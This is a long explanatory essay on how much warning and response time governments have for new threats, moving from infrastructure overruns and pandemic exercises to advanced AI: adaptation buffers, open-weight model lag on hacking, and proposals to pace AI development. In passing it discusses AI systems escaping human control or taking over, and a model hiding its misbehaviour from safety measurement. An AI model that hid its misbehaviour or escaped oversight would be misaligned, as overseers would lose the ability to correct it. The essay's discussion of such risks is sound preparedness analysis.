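Governments finish projects late even with large staffs. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014) found that eight in ten large dams took longer than planned. The average overrun was 44%, or 2.3 years, and the median was 27%. Nuclear projects do worse. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) found that, of 200 nuclear projects, half took at least 40% longer than planned and a fifth took more than twice the planned time.

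How far a project overruns its plan depends heavily on its type. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compared the costs of 11,011 projects of 23 types. On average, solar farms cost 1% more than planned and nuclear waste stores cost 233% more. They argue that projects go better when builders repeat one standard unit, such as a solar cell, than when they design everything for one site. Delays show a similar pattern. Hydroelectric dams run later than wind and solar farms, according to the *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019).

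Alexander Budzier told the Project Management Institute, in *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026), that only 8% of the projects in his data finished on budget and on time. In his experience, the clearest warning of a cost overrun is a team calling its project unique, because the team then stops learning from earlier projects. People who plan for a new threat are especially likely to see their project as unique.

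Some of the optimism is insincere. A sponsor may quote a short schedule to win approval, and better forecasting won't fix that. The nuclear figures also probably understate the problem for new threats, because they measure delays from the final decision to build and so cover only development and deployment. A response to a new threat must first go through detection, acceptance and decision.

### Reference class forecasting

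Reference class forecasting starts from how long similar efforts took. The forecaster finds comparable past projects, works out the distribution of their results, and places the new project within it. The forecaster should adjust the estimate only for reasons backed by evidence. The American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005, according to *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013).

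*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) explains the method with a story of Kahneman's. He once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, whose members guessed that they would need another 18 to 30 months, but they took eight years. After they guessed, Kahneman asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert, whose own guess had been in the same range, recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years.

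Suppose an agency plans its response to a new livestock disease. It looks up five earlier outbreaks and records how many months each stage took. All the figures are invented.

| | Detection | Acceptance | Decision | Development | Deployment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Outbreak A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Outbreak B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 18 |
| Outbreak C | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
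| Outbreak D | 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 26 |
| Outbreak E | 3 | 2 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 40 |

No past response was as fast as the plan at every stage, though each number in the plan looks reasonable because some past response completed that stage equally fast. The median total is 20 months, nearly double the plan's 11. To set a date that four of the five past responses would have met, the agency should allow 26 months. If the response window is 18 months, only two of the five would have been in time, even though the plan seems to leave seven months to spare.

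The agency can then adjust for real differences. If it has a working vaccine in storage, it can remove the development column, which leaves a median of 15 months. It should also look for unfinished cases, since a sixth outbreak still uncontrolled after 30 months would raise the original median from 20 to 23 months.

The method depends on choosing the right cases, and five are too few to show how long the worst delays can be. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged in 1977 that nobody had systematically tested their procedure. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* reports that the method has since proved more accurate than conventional forecasting, but its authors helped develop the method. Buehler and colleagues removed the bias in an experiment, which is better evidence for the basic idea, though only for small tasks.

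### Crimson Contagion

In 2019 HHS rehearsed a pandemic much like COVID-19. Its Crimson Contagion series ended with a four-day exercise in August, involving 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists carried a new influenza virus out of China, and it reached the United States through Chicago. The scenario's forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

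HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes widespread confusion among officials about whether HHS or the disaster agency FEMA was in charge. HHS could not give orders to other departments. It would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and supplies, but Congress often takes two months or more to provide emergency money. The country could not make enough masks, needles or vaccine, and other countries would be trying to buy the same imports. The stockpiled vaccine did not match the virus in the scenario, so it could serve only as a first, priming dose.

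Players began the exercise 47 days after the scenario's first American case, when HHS had already declared an emergency. They therefore did not practice noticing the virus or persuading leaders that it was dangerous. Much of the American delay in 2020 came from the time leaders took to accept the danger.

Officials had fixed little before COVID-19 arrived. When asked what it had done, the White House pointed to an executive order on influenza vaccines, signed in September 2019, and to a later effort to increase funding for the HHS pandemic programme. *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, a New York Times article reprinted by Pulse Uganda, reports that Congress heard about the supply shortages in December. HHS finished its account of the exercise in January 2020, the month of the first confirmed American case.

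The first people in Wuhan probably caught the virus about three months after the exercise, too soon for anyone to have built new mask factories. But officials had known about many of the problems for longer. In 2016, a White House review of the Ebola response made recommendations for every department, and few of the main faults it identified led to action. The White House did set up an office for pandemics, then folded it into another office in 2018. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) counted 74 exercises for biological emergencies between 2009 and 2019, but found that the agencies did not routinely examine the results together for recurring problems.

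The exercise was too pessimistic about funding. The White House asked Congress for emergency funds on 24 February 2020, and President Trump signed an $8.3 billion bill 11 days later. But the government had waited 52 days after the first formal notice to ask.

### The Global Health Security Index

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, compiled it from 140 questions in six categories, according to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*. The United States came first and Britain second.

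By June 2020 both were among the worst-hit countries, while Jamaica and Fiji, which ranked among the least prepared, had almost eliminated the virus. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* used such mismatches to argue against relying on the scores. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found that countries with higher scores tended to report higher death rates up to July 2020, though the correlation was weak (0.31). *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reported that most of the published tests also counted against the index.

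These tests mostly relied on reported deaths, but well-prepared countries record a larger share of their deaths. Suppose one country loses 1,000 people per million and records 90% of the deaths, while another loses 1,500 and records 30%. The first country did better, but its reported death rate is twice as high, at 900 per million compared with 450. Countries with high scores also tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 is deadlier for older people.

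*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for both problems and for income. In the reported figures, each 10% increase in the index was associated with 3% more deaths after 300 days. After the corrections, it was associated with about 10% fewer deaths, with a margin of error from no difference to nearly 20% fewer.

The result also changed over time. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at the main EU countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so higher scores went with lower death rates, as the designers of the index would have hoped.

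The index therefore seems to measure something useful, but it can't predict how long a particular government will take to act. The United States had laboratories, money and experts in January 2020, and its leaders still took 70 days to treat the virus as a serious threat.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

Planners can also misjudge how much warning they will have. In July 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) told President Truman that the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest, but most probably in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the explosion within a week, but a CIA estimate dated 20 September still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

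The CIA's estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb would have given anyone planning international control about eight years from the first American test. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb after four years and one month. American analysts had underestimated how much uranium the Soviet Union could obtain and did not know how much its spies had learned.

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the scientists who ran American wartime research, had come much closer. In 1944 they advised that any country with good scientific and technical resources could catch up in three or four years. The American project was taking about that long, so it was a better guide to how long the Soviet one would take than detailed but incomplete intelligence was.

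### When planners expect the worst

Intelligence agencies have also overestimated threats. In the late 1950s American agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles by the early 1960s. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, they put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. By then the United States had sped up its own missile programme.

Many experts underestimated how fast the world would respond to COVID-19. One early paper, *Alternative Global Health Security Indexes for Risk Analysis of COVID-19*, expressed little optimism about a vaccine because nobody had produced one for SARS or MERS. Those diseases were a poor reference class because SARS had disappeared and MERS had stayed rare, so companies had little reason to finish a vaccine for either. According to The American Scholar's *Pandemic Preparation*, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, who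 had long warned of pandemics, was impressed that work on vaccines and treatments began within a month of the virus's discovery. A colleague in the field was surprised that New York's hospitals could take in so many very sick people.

In late June 2020, researchers at McGill University asked 28 vaccine experts when the American or Canadian public would be able to get a vaccine. The experts' average best guess was September or October 2021, and the earliest date they thought realistic was June 2021. Every American adult was eligible for a vaccine by 19 April 2021. Early in 2020, Anthony Fauci had forecast 12 to 18 months, which was too long for the first authorisation but about right for general availability.

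A fast response to a threat that never arrives can do harm. In early 1976 a swine flu virus killed a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people that autumn, but the expected epidemic never came. It stopped the vaccinations in December after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis. The 2009 influenza pandemic was milder than officials had first feared, and France used about six million of the 94 million vaccine doses it had ordered.

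Governments can accept some waste of this kind. If one alarm in four is real, a government that spends $10 billion on supplies at every alarm spends $40 billion for each real pandemic. This is worthwhile if the early supplies prevent more than $40 billion of harm. Ordering a vaccine early risks only money, but injecting it early also risks people's health. In 1976 some scientists advised the US government to make the vaccine, store it and wait for a second outbreak before using it.

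## How much time advanced AI may leave

Forecasts of the response window for advanced AI range from less than a day, in Bostrom's fast takeoff, to several decades. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and they also mean different things by the window. If the danger is criminals misusing AI, the window closes when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and easy to get, which may be months after the first model has it. If the danger is an AI system that nobody can control, the window closes when someone builds it. AI may also help people invent new weapons, each of which would have its own emergence date and response window.

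### Adaptation buffers

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to reduce harm from AI. Developers and governments can change what AI systems can do or who can use them, for example by blocking dangerous requests. Society can also adapt, which means taking the capability and its spread as given and changing everything else. Bernardi and colleagues expect restrictions to weaken as training gets cheaper. In 2020 the computing to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

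Adaptation can interrupt the harm at three points, through measures that Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick a weapons manufacturer's staff into revealing their passwords. The manufacturer can avoid some of these emails by making staff names and addresses harder to find. It can defend against the rest by training staff and installing warnings. As a remedy, it can keep false documents on its servers to make stolen files less useful.

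To adapt, a society has to identify a risk, choose a response, put it in place and check whether it works, then start again. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may raise problems faster than institutions can complete this cycle. They point out that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), by former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, suggests that the time to respond is limited. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Governments that wanted to permanently stop a capability from spreading would have to monitor ever smaller computers. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less uranium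 every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land.

Toner proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance in leading models and its wide availability. During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can screen orders for dangerous DNA, stockpile protective equipment, or help power companies and hospitals secure their networks. Toner offers these as rough examples and leaves the full list to specialists.

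Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying the release of models that anyone can download, and forecasters can lengthen it by predicting a capability before any model has it, so that the work starts sooner. A buffer can also vanish if someone steals a leading model or discovers a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online in 2023, a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request.

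Toner doubts that buffers would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She also excludes from her argument the danger that AI systems escape human control, because people have long experience with the misuse of powerful tools but none with machines more capable than they are.

### How far open models lag behind

The length of the buffer depends mainly on open-weight models, whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. After release, developers cannot withdraw these models, ban a user or see what people do with them. Companies keep the weights of most leading models private.

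Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated attacks against whole networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

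The best open model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai. On the short tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the long attack it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the results from long attacks less because it has only a few of these tests, and the simulated networks had no defenders.

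The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives several more estimates.

| Measured by | Skill | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
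| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The methods differ too much for the table to show a trend, but six months is a reasonable round figure for hacking. That figure may not hold for the next capability. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI would not predict when open models would match them. Its results also cover only hacking, so they don't show how long the buffer would be for biological weapons.

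Capabilities become cheaper as they spread. AISI estimated that a full attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

Defenders sometimes have much less time than the buffer suggests. Developers of the Firefox browser publish their code as they write it, so a security fix is visible before the next release delivers it to users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that another open model, GLM-5.3, could turn these fixes into working attacks before users received them. The model did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

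### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that the leading AI models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) says, "The timeline is not years, it is months".

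News reports were more specific than the agencies' statement. In *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, a CNN report, Regan (2026) wrote of AI models that could "overwhelm the defenses" of governments and businesses. The agencies did not go that far, and they expected AI to improve defence over time. CyberScoop, a security news site, took the statement to mean that hacking abilities then confined to restricted models would become broadly available within the year. It also noted that the agencies cited no secret sources. The agencies gave no probability or method either, so nobody can say exactly what would prove them wrong. Still, a horizon of months fits the lag that AISI measured.

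The agencies told organisations to disconnect systems that need not be online, install fixes faster, replace unsupported equipment, limit who has access, and rehearse for a breach. They acknowledged that none of this was new. These measures need no development, so the whole buffer is available for deploying them. But organisations had often put them off for years.

### A century of technology in a decade

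In Forethought's paper on the intelligence explosion, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider the risk of many threats arriving close together. They imagine the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. About 200 days would pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic test. The Cuban missile crisis, which took 13 days, would last about 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

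MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if advanced AI sped up technology, people would not speed up with it. If technology advanced ten times as fast, the effect would be the same as if it advanced at its usual pace while everyone was awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day, a tenth of a normal waking day. In the 93 months that OSHA takes on average to issue a workplace standard, technology would change as much as it now does in 77 years.

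Their argument has four main premises:

1. The amount of research work that AI can do is growing far faster than the amount people can do.
2. This growth will continue until AI can replace human researchers, and for some time afterwards.
3. More research work will produce much faster technological progress.
4. Human decisions and institutions will not speed up to match.

The growth of AI is the best measured of these. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010, and that better algorithms make each unit of computing about three times as effective every year. Anthropic informally estimates that improvements made after the main training multiply this by roughly three again. The combined growth is about 40 times a year, which MacAskill and Moorhouse cautiously put at more than 30. The figures for recent models are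 uncertain because companies publish little, so outsiders have to estimate.

One estimate is that AI's total research labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. If human effort grows by 4% a year, 500 times that rate is 2,000%, which multiplies AI's effort by 21 each year. If AI starts out doing 1% as much research as people do, a year later it does about 20% as much, and total research has grown by only about a quarter. In the following year the total more than quadruples, so someone watching only the total would have little warning.

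Whether this growth can continue is disputed. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect at least some acceleration once AI does more of the research on AI. But they note that shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real research could slow it down.

The step from more research to faster progress is weaker because, as Grace said of renewable energy, more effort does not reliably bring faster improvement. Some of the work is also physical. If half the time needed to develop a drug goes on experiments that AI can't speed up, making the other half ten times faster cuts the total by only 45%. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would speed up most in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive. An average of a century's progress in a decade could therefore include some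 fields that hardly change and others that change faster than anyone can follow.

Few people dispute that institutions are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. He writes that AI models could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at the big AI developers. But the wartime cases show that institutions don't always move at the same speed, and Chan and colleagues point out that rapid AI progress could attract political attention and prompt reforms. It could also push governments into hasty rules that they can't enforce.

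### The case that adoption will be slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people and organisations to take decades to adopt AI, and they reject the idea that it will transform the world within a few years. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats inventing a method, developing products and adopting them as separate stages. Electricity also took decades to adopt. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned their buildings and the way their staff worked, which took nearly 40 years.

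AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. Such failures make hospitals careful. Headline figures can also exaggerate how much AI is used. A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but the technology assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

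If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, institutions will have time to see the harm and adjust, as they did with earlier technologies. The two still want governments to prepare, and like Toner, they would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can have AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is strongest for changes that need the consent of many organisations, such as replacing workers or redesigning hospitals. Criminals can skip the safety tests, staff training and legal advice that slow a hospital down. Slow adoption may even help them, because hospitals will be slow to use AI for defence. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that attackers still have to get past existing protections, and that software companies can use the same tools to find and repair flaws first.

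People who work on open models have the same argument. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can protect against millions more. His company had used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. Both may be right about different defenders, since a company with good engineers can use a new tool immediately, but most owners of systems that stay unfixed for a long time have no such engineers.

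### What AI can do for the response

AI could also shorten the response time. Companies can give defenders their best models before attackers have anything as good, as Bernardi and colleagues recommend. Defenders could then find and repair flaws before attackers can use an open model to exploit them. Toner thinks this would work to some extent in some cases but would not be enough by itself.

AI could save more time at some stages of the response than at others. It can make detection much faster where the signs of a threat are already in digital records, such as computer logs, program code or genetic sequences, but it has no data to analyze where nobody collects samples from patients.

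People can accept sooner that a danger is real when AI is used to demonstrate it, as in the AI-assisted audit of PHP. Such a demonstration is harder to arrange for a pathogen, and it is less likely to persuade a company like Chisso, which had a product to defend.

AI can draft a rule, summarise thousands of public comments and model the rule's effects, which would shorten the work before a decision. But it doesn't shorten a legally required notice period or make rival governments agree. Forethought expects that the speed of human thought and fixed institutional schedules will still limit decision-making, even with superintelligent advisers. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to remove rules that needlessly prevent officials from using advanced AI before officials need it.

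Advanced AI can greatly shorten development time for software, and for vaccines when the difficulty is choosing a design. Vaccine trials still have to wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond. Deployment can be almost automatic for a browser that updates itself, but it remains slow when a factory relies on old machines, a rural clinic has to keep vaccines refrigerated, or people distrust the authorities.

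AI may speed up the threats more than the defences. Chan and colleagues note that improvements in a model's safety are harder to measure than improvements in its capability, partly because a model may hide its misbehaviour. Automated research works best on goals that are easy to measure, so safety could fall behind. The order in which capabilities arrive also matters. If AI can forecast attacks before it can help with biological weapons, faster research would leave the world better defended.

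### When hardening the world may not help

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that none of this preparation would work against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train such systems without understanding them and so can't ensure that the systems have the goals people want. Governments can secure their laboratories and power stations against the attacks they can imagine, but a superintelligence with other goals could, in their view, defeat humanity by methods nobody had thought of.

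Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to have only one chance. A safety method may work on every weaker system and then fail on the first one powerful enough to escape. A society can usually learn from such a failure, but no one would survive this one. The effective response would therefore have to be complete before the emergence date, as with mirror bacteria. For this reason, they want an international ban on building superintelligence and see little value in spending extra years hardening the world while the building continues.

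This conclusion assumes that people will fail to control a superintelligence's goals and that ordinary defences will hardly slow it down. Many researchers dispute one or both claims. A system that needed factories, laboratories or human helpers would have to act in the physical world, where defenders could notice and interrupt it. AI may also remain dangerous but beatable for a long period, during which better security would reduce the harm and give defenders more time. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, adaptation buffers could still be useful against criminals with less capable systems.

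### Proposals to slow AI down

Slowing AI development could also give the world more time to respond. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). That September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI to improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

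In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) added a proposal that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next one. Amodei calls the wait "a control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reactor, because it would limit how quickly AI can speed up its own development. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait.

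Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI echoed Amodei's calls for guardrails. Amodei describes six weeks as "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He says Anthropic wanted the time to improve its security and its models' alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay.

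Forecasters have estimated how much time such measures would gain. Most of the estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes scenarios of AI development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's latest model of an AI takeoff. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) studies a limit on the share of computing that companies use to make AI more capable. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the estimate for Anthropic's delay.

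| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days (median) |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait before using each new model for research | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Rapid self-improvement of AI | about a year |

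Anthropic's rivals can continue during its delay, which probably explains much of the difference between six weeks and three days. A wait can cause a delay longer than the wait itself because companies must wait again with every new model. But Gould and Bostock find that the effect is still modest, since researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

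Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Of the measures in the table, only the cap on computing comes close to adding that much time. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company that spends 64% of its computing on capabilities research would cut this to 19% and use most of the rest to serve customers. Independent auditors would check its figures. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate a more durable agreement.

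The estimates all rely on the AI Futures Project's view of how AI progresses, so they are not independent evidence. They also measure delays to different events. A reader who doubts that AI will greatly speed up its own development should expect a longer window even without the waiting periods, and less benefit from them.

The AI Futures Project's July 2026 plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open, and spreading power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the United States can't slow down for that long alone because its lead over China is far shorter. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average.

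A slower American industry could keep its lead for more than seven months. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they learn from American models and could steal American methods. Amodei opposes a complete halt, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming only if China proved determined to race.

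### Exercises for an AI emergency

No published exercise appears to have timed a response to dangerous AI through all five stages. Existing exercises mostly test who would talk to whom. In June 2024 the American cyber security agency CISA brought together more than 50 AI experts from government and industry for a four-hour exercise on a security incident involving AI. It held a second exercise that September. In January 2025, seven months after the first exercise, it published a guide to sharing information, which helps with notification but doesn't stop an attack.

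Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) recorded patterns that organisers had noticed across 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which players act as governments and AI companies over a series of turns. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. The game can suggest how an agreement might fail, but not how many months that would take, because the rules set how much time passes in each turn.

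*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) is a desk study of how well the American government could detect and respond to three emergencies: an AI system escaping control, foreign theft of a powerful model, and the use of AI to spread biological weapons. It identifies gaps in the government's preparations but does not estimate a total response time.

A few single steps have explicit timings. A Californian law gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could already require companies to slow down with "little setup time", but this is a judgement and nobody has rehearsed it. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models soon after the Commerce Department restricted them, though an order could not have the same effect on a model that people had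 already downloaded.

### A six-month buffer and the five stages

Suppose a new model can break into hospital networks with little human help, and six months later anyone can download an equally capable one. The main countermeasure is a security program that hospitals must install and test. The figures below are round numbers for illustration. In this example, the stages follow one another and protection must be complete by the end of the six-month buffer.

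| Stage | Length | Latest start | Latest finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 month | 12 months before the capability appears | 11 months before |
| Acceptance | 2 months | 11 months before | 9 months before |
| Decision | 3 months | 9 months before | 6 months before |
| Development | 2 months | 6 months before | 4 months before |
| Deployment | 10 months | 4 months before | 6 months after |

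The response takes 18 months and the buffer lasts six, so the work must begin a year before the capability appears. By the time it appears, detection, acceptance, decision and development must be finished, and deployment must have been under way for four months. Detection therefore has to be a forecast, and officials have to accept the danger based on that forecast. If they wait until they see the model, hospitals won't be protected until a year after attackers can download it.

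If AI made detection and development four times as fast, it would save two and a quarter months, whereas halving the deployment time would save five months. Extending the buffer by three months, for example by delaying an open release, would move every date in the table three months later.

If a few companies can install the program automatically in one month, the total falls to nine months, and the work can begin three months before the capability appears. Only detection and acceptance must be finished in advance, and the decision can wait until the model exists.

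Hospitals are unlikely to be that fast. In Verizon's data on software fixes, organisations still left a fifth of the flaws unfixed after 180 days. At a similar pace, many hospitals would still be exposed at the end of the six months, even if the program were ready on the day the capability appeared.
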